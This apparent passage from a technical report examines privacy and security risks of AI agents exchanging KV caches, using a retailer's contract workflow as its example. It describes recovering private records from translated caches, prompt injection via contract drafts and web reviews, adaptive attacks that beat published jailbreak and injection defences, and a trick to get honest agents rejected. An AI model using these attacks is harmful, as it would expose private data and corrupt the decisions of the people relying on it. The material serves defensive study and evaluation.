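Translation can expose the contents of a credit company's cache even if the company keeps its own model secret, because it converts the cache into the format of the coordinator's model, which anyone can download.

Baser and colleagues tested an observer who knew only the receiver's model. In a model's first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token, apart from the rotation for its position. The observer can therefore compute them for the whole vocabulary in advance and match each cache entry to the closest result. They invented 500 private records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes, each with ten fields. The observer recovered 94.6 per cent of the tokens and every field of every record through the default ridge translator for the Qwen models.

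The Qwen and Ministral translators all leaked at least 94.5 per cent of tokens, and the Llama translators leaked between 79.4 and 94.1 per cent. Names and diagnoses still leaked intact, but most long numbers didn't, since one wrong digit makes an account number wrong. A better translator would leak more, because it is meant to reproduce the receiver's own keys and values, and in the first layer those identify the words.

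For the credit company, sending a translated cache is therefore almost the same as sending the records. It should send the cache only if it would be willing to send the text. The retailer should apply the same rules to the cache as to a written credit report, including in backups and debugging logs.

### Hiding caches from everyone except the receiver

Encryption protects a cache from outsiders on the network and from anyone who breaks into the place it is stored. Luo and colleagues report that operators usually leave caches unencrypted for speed. In their test, AES, the standard encryption method, took 3.0 seconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as the 3.4 seconds needed to compute the cache. At that rate, encrypting the 279 megabytes that Brito and Baquero's system sends per question would take about 0.84 seconds, more than the 0.63 seconds saved by not sending text. But the test used unoptimised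 code, and the encrypted GPU link that Asad and Grunseid measured would take only about 0.03 seconds for the same data.

Luo and colleagues' own method, KV-Cloak, took 0.015 seconds per gigabyte. It disguises a block of keys K as

K′ = SP(K + A)M

where A adds secret numbers, P shuffles the entries into a new random order for each block, and S and M are secret matrices. The receiver undoes everything except the shuffling, which attention can ignore because each key already carries its position. Llama 3.1 8B kept its score of 66.8 per cent on a general-knowledge test, and all the attacks recovered only gibberish.

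KV-Cloak is not a full replacement for encryption, though. By the paper's formula, finding the secret matrices takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ steps with blocks of 16 entries, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for AES with a 128-bit key. Larger blocks greatly increase the number of steps. Neither KV-Cloak nor encryption hides anything from the receiver, which has to reverse the protection before it can use the cache.

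### LCGuard: training a message to hide its source

To hide private details from the receiver as well, the sender has to change what the message contains. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, do this with a small trained network at the sender. For the keys K, the network computes

K′ = K + W₂ GELU(W₁ LN(K))

LN rescales the numbers to a standard range, W₁ compresses them to a quarter of their length, and W₂ expands them again. A second pair of matrices does the same for the values. HandoffGuard applies a similar small correction at the receiver, but to restore refusals.

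Training sets this network against a decoder, a second network that plays the eavesdropper. The two take turns:

1. The decoder trains on the messages the sender currently produces, to reduce L_rec, its error in reconstructing the private text.
2. The sender's network trains against the current decoder to minimise L_task − β L_rec, where L_task is the error on the agents' actual task.

The minus sign rewards the sender for increasing the decoder's reconstruction error, and β sets the weight of that reward. (The paper's summary formula reverses the signs, but its training steps have them right.) Suppose the unprotected message gives a task error of 0.5 and a reconstruction error of 0.2, while a changed message gives 0.6 and 2.0. With β = 0.5, the first scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the second scores 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Training minimizes this score, so it favors the changed message even though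 its answers are slightly worse. After training, the sender keeps its network and discards the decoder.

Asif and colleagues tested four Qwen3-4B agents in sequence on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of tasks that involve private information. Leakage in the table is one minus the benchmark's privacy score. Attack success is the share of cases in which a judge model classified a decoder's output as recovering the private text.

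| Protection | Leakage | Attack success | Task score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| PrivAct, which trains agents to write discreetly | 0.180 | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| ADAPT, which adds random noise | 0.150 | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, each agent trained separately | 0.226 | 0.259 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, all agents trained together | 0.199 | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

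PrivAct's results show that checking only what agents write can miss leaks. Its leakage score is excellent, but the decoder still succeeded almost as often as with no protection. Training all the agents together works better than training each one separately, probably because an eavesdropper can combine several messages that reveal little individually. Agents using LCGuard were still 3.6 times as fast as agents that exchanged text, compared with 4.1 times for agents that shared unprotected caches.

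The low attack success may not last against a better decoder. In a separate test with β = 0.25, Asif and colleagues raised attack success from 0.285 to 0.365 just by replacing a simple two-layer decoder with a four-layer transformer, which is still tiny compared with current language models. A real attacker could train a much larger decoder, and could do so after the sender's network had stopped changing. An attacker with a copy of that network could also do without a decoder. Because LCGuard adds no randomness, they could pass guesses through the network and compare the results with the message, as Luo and colleagues did with ordinary caches. The LCGuard paper doesn't test this attack.

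As described, LCGuard also transforms only the last layer's keys and values. Luo and colleagues could recover the text from any single layer, so a sender that passed on the other layers unchanged would still reveal it. The retailer should therefore treat LCGuard as a way to reduce casual leakage. No method of this kind can hide the missed payments from the coordinator, because the coordinator needs them to answer the question. At best it can hide details the coordinator doesn't need, such as account numbers.

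### Adding noise

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. A randomised procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two inputs A and B that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S | A) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | B) + δ

With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, including a person's data makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so the output reveals little about that person.

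Adding noise works well in federated learning because the server averages many clients' contributions, which shrinks the noise. Suppose 1,000 clients each send a number between −1 and 1, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the total. The noise hides any single client's contribution but typically shifts the average by only 0.005. A latent message comes from a single sender, so there is no averaging to shrink the noise, and noise large enough to hide the message from an eavesdropper also hides it from the receiver.

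Luo and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.2 1B. The last column shows how well the simpler version of their guessing method recovered prompts from the last layer.

| ε | Reading-comprehension score | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.457 | 0.680 |
| 10⁹ | 0.443 | 0.667 |
| 10⁸ | 0.258 | 0.604 |
| 10⁷ | 0.000 | 0.336 |

The attacker could still recover text after noise had stopped the model from answering correctly. Even the weakest protection that did noticeable damage gives no useful formal guarantee, because its bound, e to the power of 10⁸, is a number with 43 million digits. The attacker's task is probably easier than the model's, because the attacker only has to decide which of 100,000 tokens fits best and can use all the numbers in an entry to do so. Brito and Baquero found random numbers of ordinary size harmless, but they replaced only one specialist's reasoning entries,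 whereas here the noise affected every entry in the cache.

### Hiding messages makes them harder to inspect

Secure aggregation shows a federated server only the total of its clients' updates. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of −1.5, 2.5 and 1. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share −4, and the second and third share 10. They send

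- −1.5 + 7 − 4 = 1.5
- 2.5 − 7 + 10 = 5.5
- 1 + 4 − 10 = −5

The three messages add up to 2, as the real updates do, because every secret number cancels out. Real systems use very large numbers, so each message on its own looks random. The sum can still reveal something about the people in it, so operators usually combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note.

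This protection conflicts with nearly every defence against malicious clients. If the third hospital sent +284 instead of 1, the server would see only a total of 285. It couldn't clip the update, take a median or compare directions as FLTrust does, because all of these need the individual updates. The server could still use bucketing, which needs only each group's total, but bucketing withstands fewer attackers. The clients could also attach zero-knowledge proofs that their updates are below a certain size. That would stop the +284 but not a harmful update of ordinary size.

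Secure aggregation is of little use for latent messages, because the coordinator could not make sense of a sum of caches. It would suit training a ridge translator, which needs only two totals, but the participants could then no longer remove one contributor's data after discovering that it was poisoned.

The wider conflict between hiding information and checking it also applies to latent messages. If the web agent adds random noise to its cache, the retailer can no longer check the cache by recomputing it exactly. It has to accept any difference that the noise could explain, so tampering within that range could go undetected. LCGuard interferes less with checks on in-house agents, because the retailer can apply the same transformation to its recomputed copy. If the credit agent hides more of the records, the retailer also has less to compare against its own accounts.

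If both companies trust the hardware, a program in a trusted execution environment could inspect the original cache and tell the retailer only whether it passed. Otherwise, they have to choose between keeping the cache private and letting the retailer inspect it. Since translated caches leak nearly everything anyway, the retailer could ask permission to turn the credit agent's cache back into text and check it. But an attacker could leave the first layer intact and alter the others, so the retailer would also have to compute its own cache from the recovered text and compare it with the one it received, allowing for translation errors. It would be simpler for the credit agent's company to send the text.

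### Sending less

Leaving private information out of a message is more reliable than disguising it, but the sender has to leave it out at the right point.

Dropping layers from a latent message does little to limit what it reveals. Luo and colleagues needed only one layer, and when Baser and colleagues looked only at deeper layers of translated Qwen caches, classifiers trained on public text still recovered between 51 and 86 per cent of the tokens.

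Dropping the entries for sensitive words helps more, but those words may still influence later entries. If a credit report names a lender and then describes "its" decision to demand repayment, the entry for "its" may contain information about the lender's identity. Luo and colleagues say that asking the model to repeat its context still works after a cache has lost many of its entries, because the remaining ones preserve the gist.

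The credit agent should therefore remove the private details before its model processes the text. It could replace lenders' names and account numbers with placeholders, cut everything that doesn't bear on the question, and compute a new cache from the remaining text, so that the cache has none of the removed details to leak. This requires a new prefill, but the shorter report also produces a smaller cache. For a model the size of Ministral 3 3B, cutting a report from 2,000 tokens to 200 reduces the cache from 213 to 21 megabytes.

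The retailer can apply the same rule to whole documents. In a chain like LatentMAS, each agent passes on everything it received, so an outside agent near the end would get the sales figures even if it only needed a supplier's name. The coordinator should instead send the credit agent a short question in text. It should also keep the credit agent's cache out of the shared store and delete it once the retailer has decided on the contract.

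## Testing the defences and deciding when to fall back to text

The simple alternative to a defended latent channel is to send text. To choose between them, the retailer needs to know how much its agents gain from exchanging caches instead of text, how much of that gain remains with the defences running, and how often attacks still succeed.

### Choosing the comparisons

The basic comparison is with native inference, using the same prompt, settings and random seeds, so that any difference comes from the handoff. Baser and colleagues measured every attack this way. They also found that translation alone lowered the receiver's scores by between 3.0 and 14.4 points on general knowledge and by up to 46.0 points on maths.

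It also helps to know how the receiver does with no message at all. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, tested eleven ways of repairing or compressing reused caches on 2,150 questions and scored each one by

share recovered = (score with reused cache − score without documents) / (score when reading the documents − score without documents)

If the coordinator gets 50 questions right without the credit report, 80 when it reads the report and 74 from a cache, the cache preserves 80 per cent of the gain from reading the report. The share can be negative. When reused caches stored each number in only 4 bits, the average share for questions that need several documents was −0.03, so the models did slightly worse than with no documents.

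Comparing the team with a text version that has the same roles, model and questions shows whether the latent channel is worth defending. But a gain over text may not come from what the messages contain. On hard maths problems in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points, but swapping in messages from other questions still raised it by 8.3. With Qwen3-8B, 8.1 of the 10.0 points remained after the swap. These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact share of the gain due to content is uncertain. Content should matter more to the retailer, whose specialists know things that the coordinator doesn't.

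Tests of attacks need random changes of the same size and in the same place for comparison, as Wang and colleagues used. Undefended models mostly tolerate such noise, so withstanding it is little evidence that a defence works. Testers also have to check that outputs are still well formed. Wang and colleagues excluded settings that produced many garbled answers, because those show a broken system rather than a successful deception. An employee would notice gibberish but might miss a plausible recommendation to sign. Accuracy measurements should still count garbled answers as wrong, along with refusals of harmless requests, so that a defence can't look perfect by refusing everything.

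Any defence that rejects peers also needs to be compared with dropping peers at random at the same rate. Brito and Baquero tested a verifier that read the specialists' summaries. When random numbers replaced part of one specialist's cache, the verifier raised accuracy from zero to 15.4 per cent. It couldn't have identified the bad specialist, because it never saw the caches and the attack hadn't changed the summaries. Accuracy rose because the verifier rejected many specialists. Even without an attack, it let through only 146 of the 279 megabytes of cache per question. Rejecting half of the specialists at random would remove the bad one about half the time, which would give an accuracy of about 16 per cent, half of the normal 32.

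The hardest test of a defence is an attacker who knows how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted instructions so that the model keeps to its task. Standard attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, often by presenting the malicious task as a step the model had to complete first.

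If a defence relies on a secret, as HandoffGuard does, the retailer should test it against attackers who know the secret and attackers who don't. Testing against those who know it shows how well the defence would work if the secret leaked.

### Counting flipped answers

On the 65 HiddenBench questions, Brito and Baquero's latent team got 22 right and their text team got 15, or 33.8 and 23.1 per cent. Because both teams answered the same questions, the best test looks at the answers that flipped. Only one set of counts fits their totals and their p-value:

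| | Text team right | Text team wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Latent team right** | 10 | 12 |
| **Latent team wrong** | 5 | 38 |

The McNemar test ignores the 48 questions on which both teams were right or both were wrong. If the teams were equally good, each of the other 17 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + … + C(17,5)] / 2¹⁷ = 18,804 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

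Equally good teams would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the latent team's advantage runs from −1.5 to +23.1 points, so the latent team could still be slightly worse than the text team. If answers kept flipping at the same rates, a test would need roughly 180 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

Repeating the test on the same questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty, which comes from having only 65 questions. Brito and Baquero ran this comparison three times and got identical answers, because their system always picks the most likely word.

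Small tests are even less informative when a defence appears perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a defence stops every attack, the usual formula gives an error of zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for zero failures in n independent tests has an upper limit of

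z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence

A defence that stopped all 65 attacks in a test could still let through up to 5.6 per cent of attacks. If it stopped all 7,405 attacks in a larger test, that limit would fall to 0.05 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues also warn that questions about the same passage aren't independent. If the retailer asks 200 questions about ten suppliers, it has less evidence than 200 independent questions would give.

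Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If ten jailbreak templates have no effect and the tests are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level. Baser and colleagues found 93 significant increases across their templates and translators, and 79 remained significant after they tightened the threshold to account for testing ten templates.

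The retailer should also choose the largest performance loss it would accept from a defence, such as one point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the loss stays within that limit. A loss that isn't statistically significant could still be larger than the limit. None of the main maths comparisons in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* was precise enough to rule out effects larger than one point.

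### What latent messages gain over text

Brito and Baquero's larger tests make a much stronger case for latent messages. The times below are estimates that assume the specialists work in parallel.

| Test | Questions | Text | Latent | Time with text | Time with caches | Cache per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-4B | 65 | 23.1% | 33.8% | 3.01 s | 2.38 s | 279 MB |
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B | 65 | 26.2% | 41.5% | 6.38 s | 3.35 s | 279 MB |
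| HotPotQA, Qwen3-4B | 7,405 | 24.4% | 45.0% | 1.10 s | 0.36 s | 134 MB |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B | 7,405 | 37.8% | 52.8% | 1.11 s | 0.36 s | 134 MB |

The 20.6-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, since the margin of error with 7,405 questions is at most about 1.8 points. The larger model's advantage on HiddenBench was also significant (p = 0.031).

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of caches, though. The specialists in the text team sent only short summaries, while the caches covered everything the specialists had read. Some of the gain may come from sending more information, and a text team that forwarded the relevant passages might do better. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-4B got 18 questions right when it read all the evidence itself, compared with 22 for the latent team, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

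In *HyLaT*, which combines text with latent messages, switching the trained agents to text alone slightly improved accuracy but used many more tokens and took much longer. Falling back to text may therefore mostly reduce speed in some systems and accuracy in others.

The estimated times come from runs on single machines. Sending 279 megabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would add about 0.22 seconds, a third of the 0.63 seconds that the caches save in the first row. *LatCom* (2026) makes caches smaller by keeping the prompt entries that receive the most attention during the sender's wordless reasoning. This could weaken security, because the method would probably keep an entry that an attacker had designed to attract attention.

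Translating a cache saves more time on longer inputs. Heo and colleagues report that translation is between 2.7 and 25 times as fast as having the receiver read the text. When Qwen3 14B sent to Qwen3 32B, translation took 0.28 seconds instead of 6.98 for 32,768 tokens, and 0.07 seconds instead of 1.15 for about 8,000. For 64 tokens, it saved less than 0.05 seconds. These figures exclude the sender's own prefill, which adds time unless the sender had to read the text anyway.

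### When a check fails

If a cache fails a check, the coordinator can drop that specialist or use its text summary instead. Brito and Baquero tried both with one failed specialist per question. On HiddenBench, dropping the specialist gave 33.8 per cent and using its summary gave 18.5 per cent. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the figures were 45.0 and 46.0 per cent, a difference of one question.

The HiddenBench result is surprising because 18.5 per cent is also below the 23.1 per cent the team scored when every specialist sent text. Perhaps the coordinator handles a mixture of caches and text badly, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The two responses differ by ten questions, and the p-value for that difference could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.12, depending on how many answers flipped in each direction. The retailer shouldn't adopt either response as a general rule on this evidence.

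A third response is to have the coordinator read the specialist's original documents. This should preserve more evidence than a one-line summary, but it requires a prefill and isn't possible for the credit agent's private records.

The retailer also needs a rejection cap, a limit on how many specialists the coordinator may drop for one question. If two of the four specialists are malicious, a cap of one, as in Brito and Baquero's size check, leaves at least one of them in place. A cap of two lets the coordinator discard half of the evidence. The right cap depends on how many specialists are malicious, which the retailer can't know in advance.

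An attacker can exploit the cap by getting an honest specialist rejected. Suppose the coordinator rejects any specialist whose keys are more than 1.25 times the median size, and three honest specialists have key sizes of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. If the fourth specialist's key size is 1.1, the median is 1.1 and everyone passes. If a malicious fourth specialist shrinks its keys to 0.5, the median falls to 1.0 and the coordinator rejects the honest specialist at 1.3. That rejection uses up the cap, and the malicious cache stays. No published test covers this attack, but a separate fixed limit for each sender would prevent it.

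Authentication creates a similar opening. An intruder who can't forge the credit agent's tag can still change one bit of its cache so that the tag no longer matches. If the coordinator then drops the credit agent and carries on, the intruder has hidden the missed loan payments. If a tag doesn't match, the coordinator should ask for the message again. The retailer should also decide beforehand which specialists it can't do without. For this contract, a missing credit report should stop the signing. An attacker could then delay a good contract, but that is usually less harmful than signing a bad one.

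### What the retailer should accept

The sales agent is the best candidate for sending a cache because it runs the same model as the coordinator and reads only the retailer's figures. The coordinator can check the cache's tag on arrival and recompute the cache while an employee reads the recommendation, so these checks add little delay.

The contract agent is a harder case because the supplier may have written the draft. The agent's cache is good enough for routine questions, such as when the contract expires. Before anyone signs, the coordinator should read the text of the draft, which takes about as long as recomputing the cache and lets the coordinator use its own training against prompt injection.

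The web agent should send text, since anyone can write a review and most reviews are too short for a cache to save much time. The credit agent should send text too, because the retailer can't recompute its cache and translating it wouldn't keep the records private. The retailer then doesn't need a translator.

The cache store can keep serving entries when all the preceding text matches exactly. It shouldn't reuse a passage's cache after different text.

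| Component | Choice | Remaining risk | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | Accept its cache, with checks | False figures in the sales records | A failed tag or mismatched recomputation: switch to text |
| Contract agent | Accept its cache, with checks, for routine questions; text before signing | Hidden instructions in the draft | Instructions found in any draft: text for every question |
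| Web agent | Text only | Planted instructions and false reviews | Long reports, and several hundred paired tests in which a cache led to no more obeyed instructions than text |
| Credit agent | Text only | A false or incomplete report | Very long reports, a vetted and attested model, and paired safety tests with a translator the retailer fitted itself |
| Translator | Not in use | None while it stays off | A decision to accept the credit agent's cache |
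| Cache store | Accept exact matches without further checks | Leaks through timing; hardware faults | Sharing the hardware with other customers: a separate store or none |

Switching to text removes the risks of altered numbers, faulty translation and relying on another model's reading of the input. But a specialist can still lie, and text can still carry planted instructions. All twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were for models that read text themselves, and they included Meta-SecAlign, the injection defence that a cache handoff weakens. An employee therefore still has to approve any large order or contract, but with text they can at least read what the specialist sent.

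With these choices, only the sales agent's cache would contribute to the decision to sign. Using it would save little time unless the sales records are very long, and the HiddenBench result suggests that mixing caches with text may lower accuracy. The retailer should compare this mixed team with an all-text one on a few hundred questions, and use text for the whole decision until the mixed team does better.
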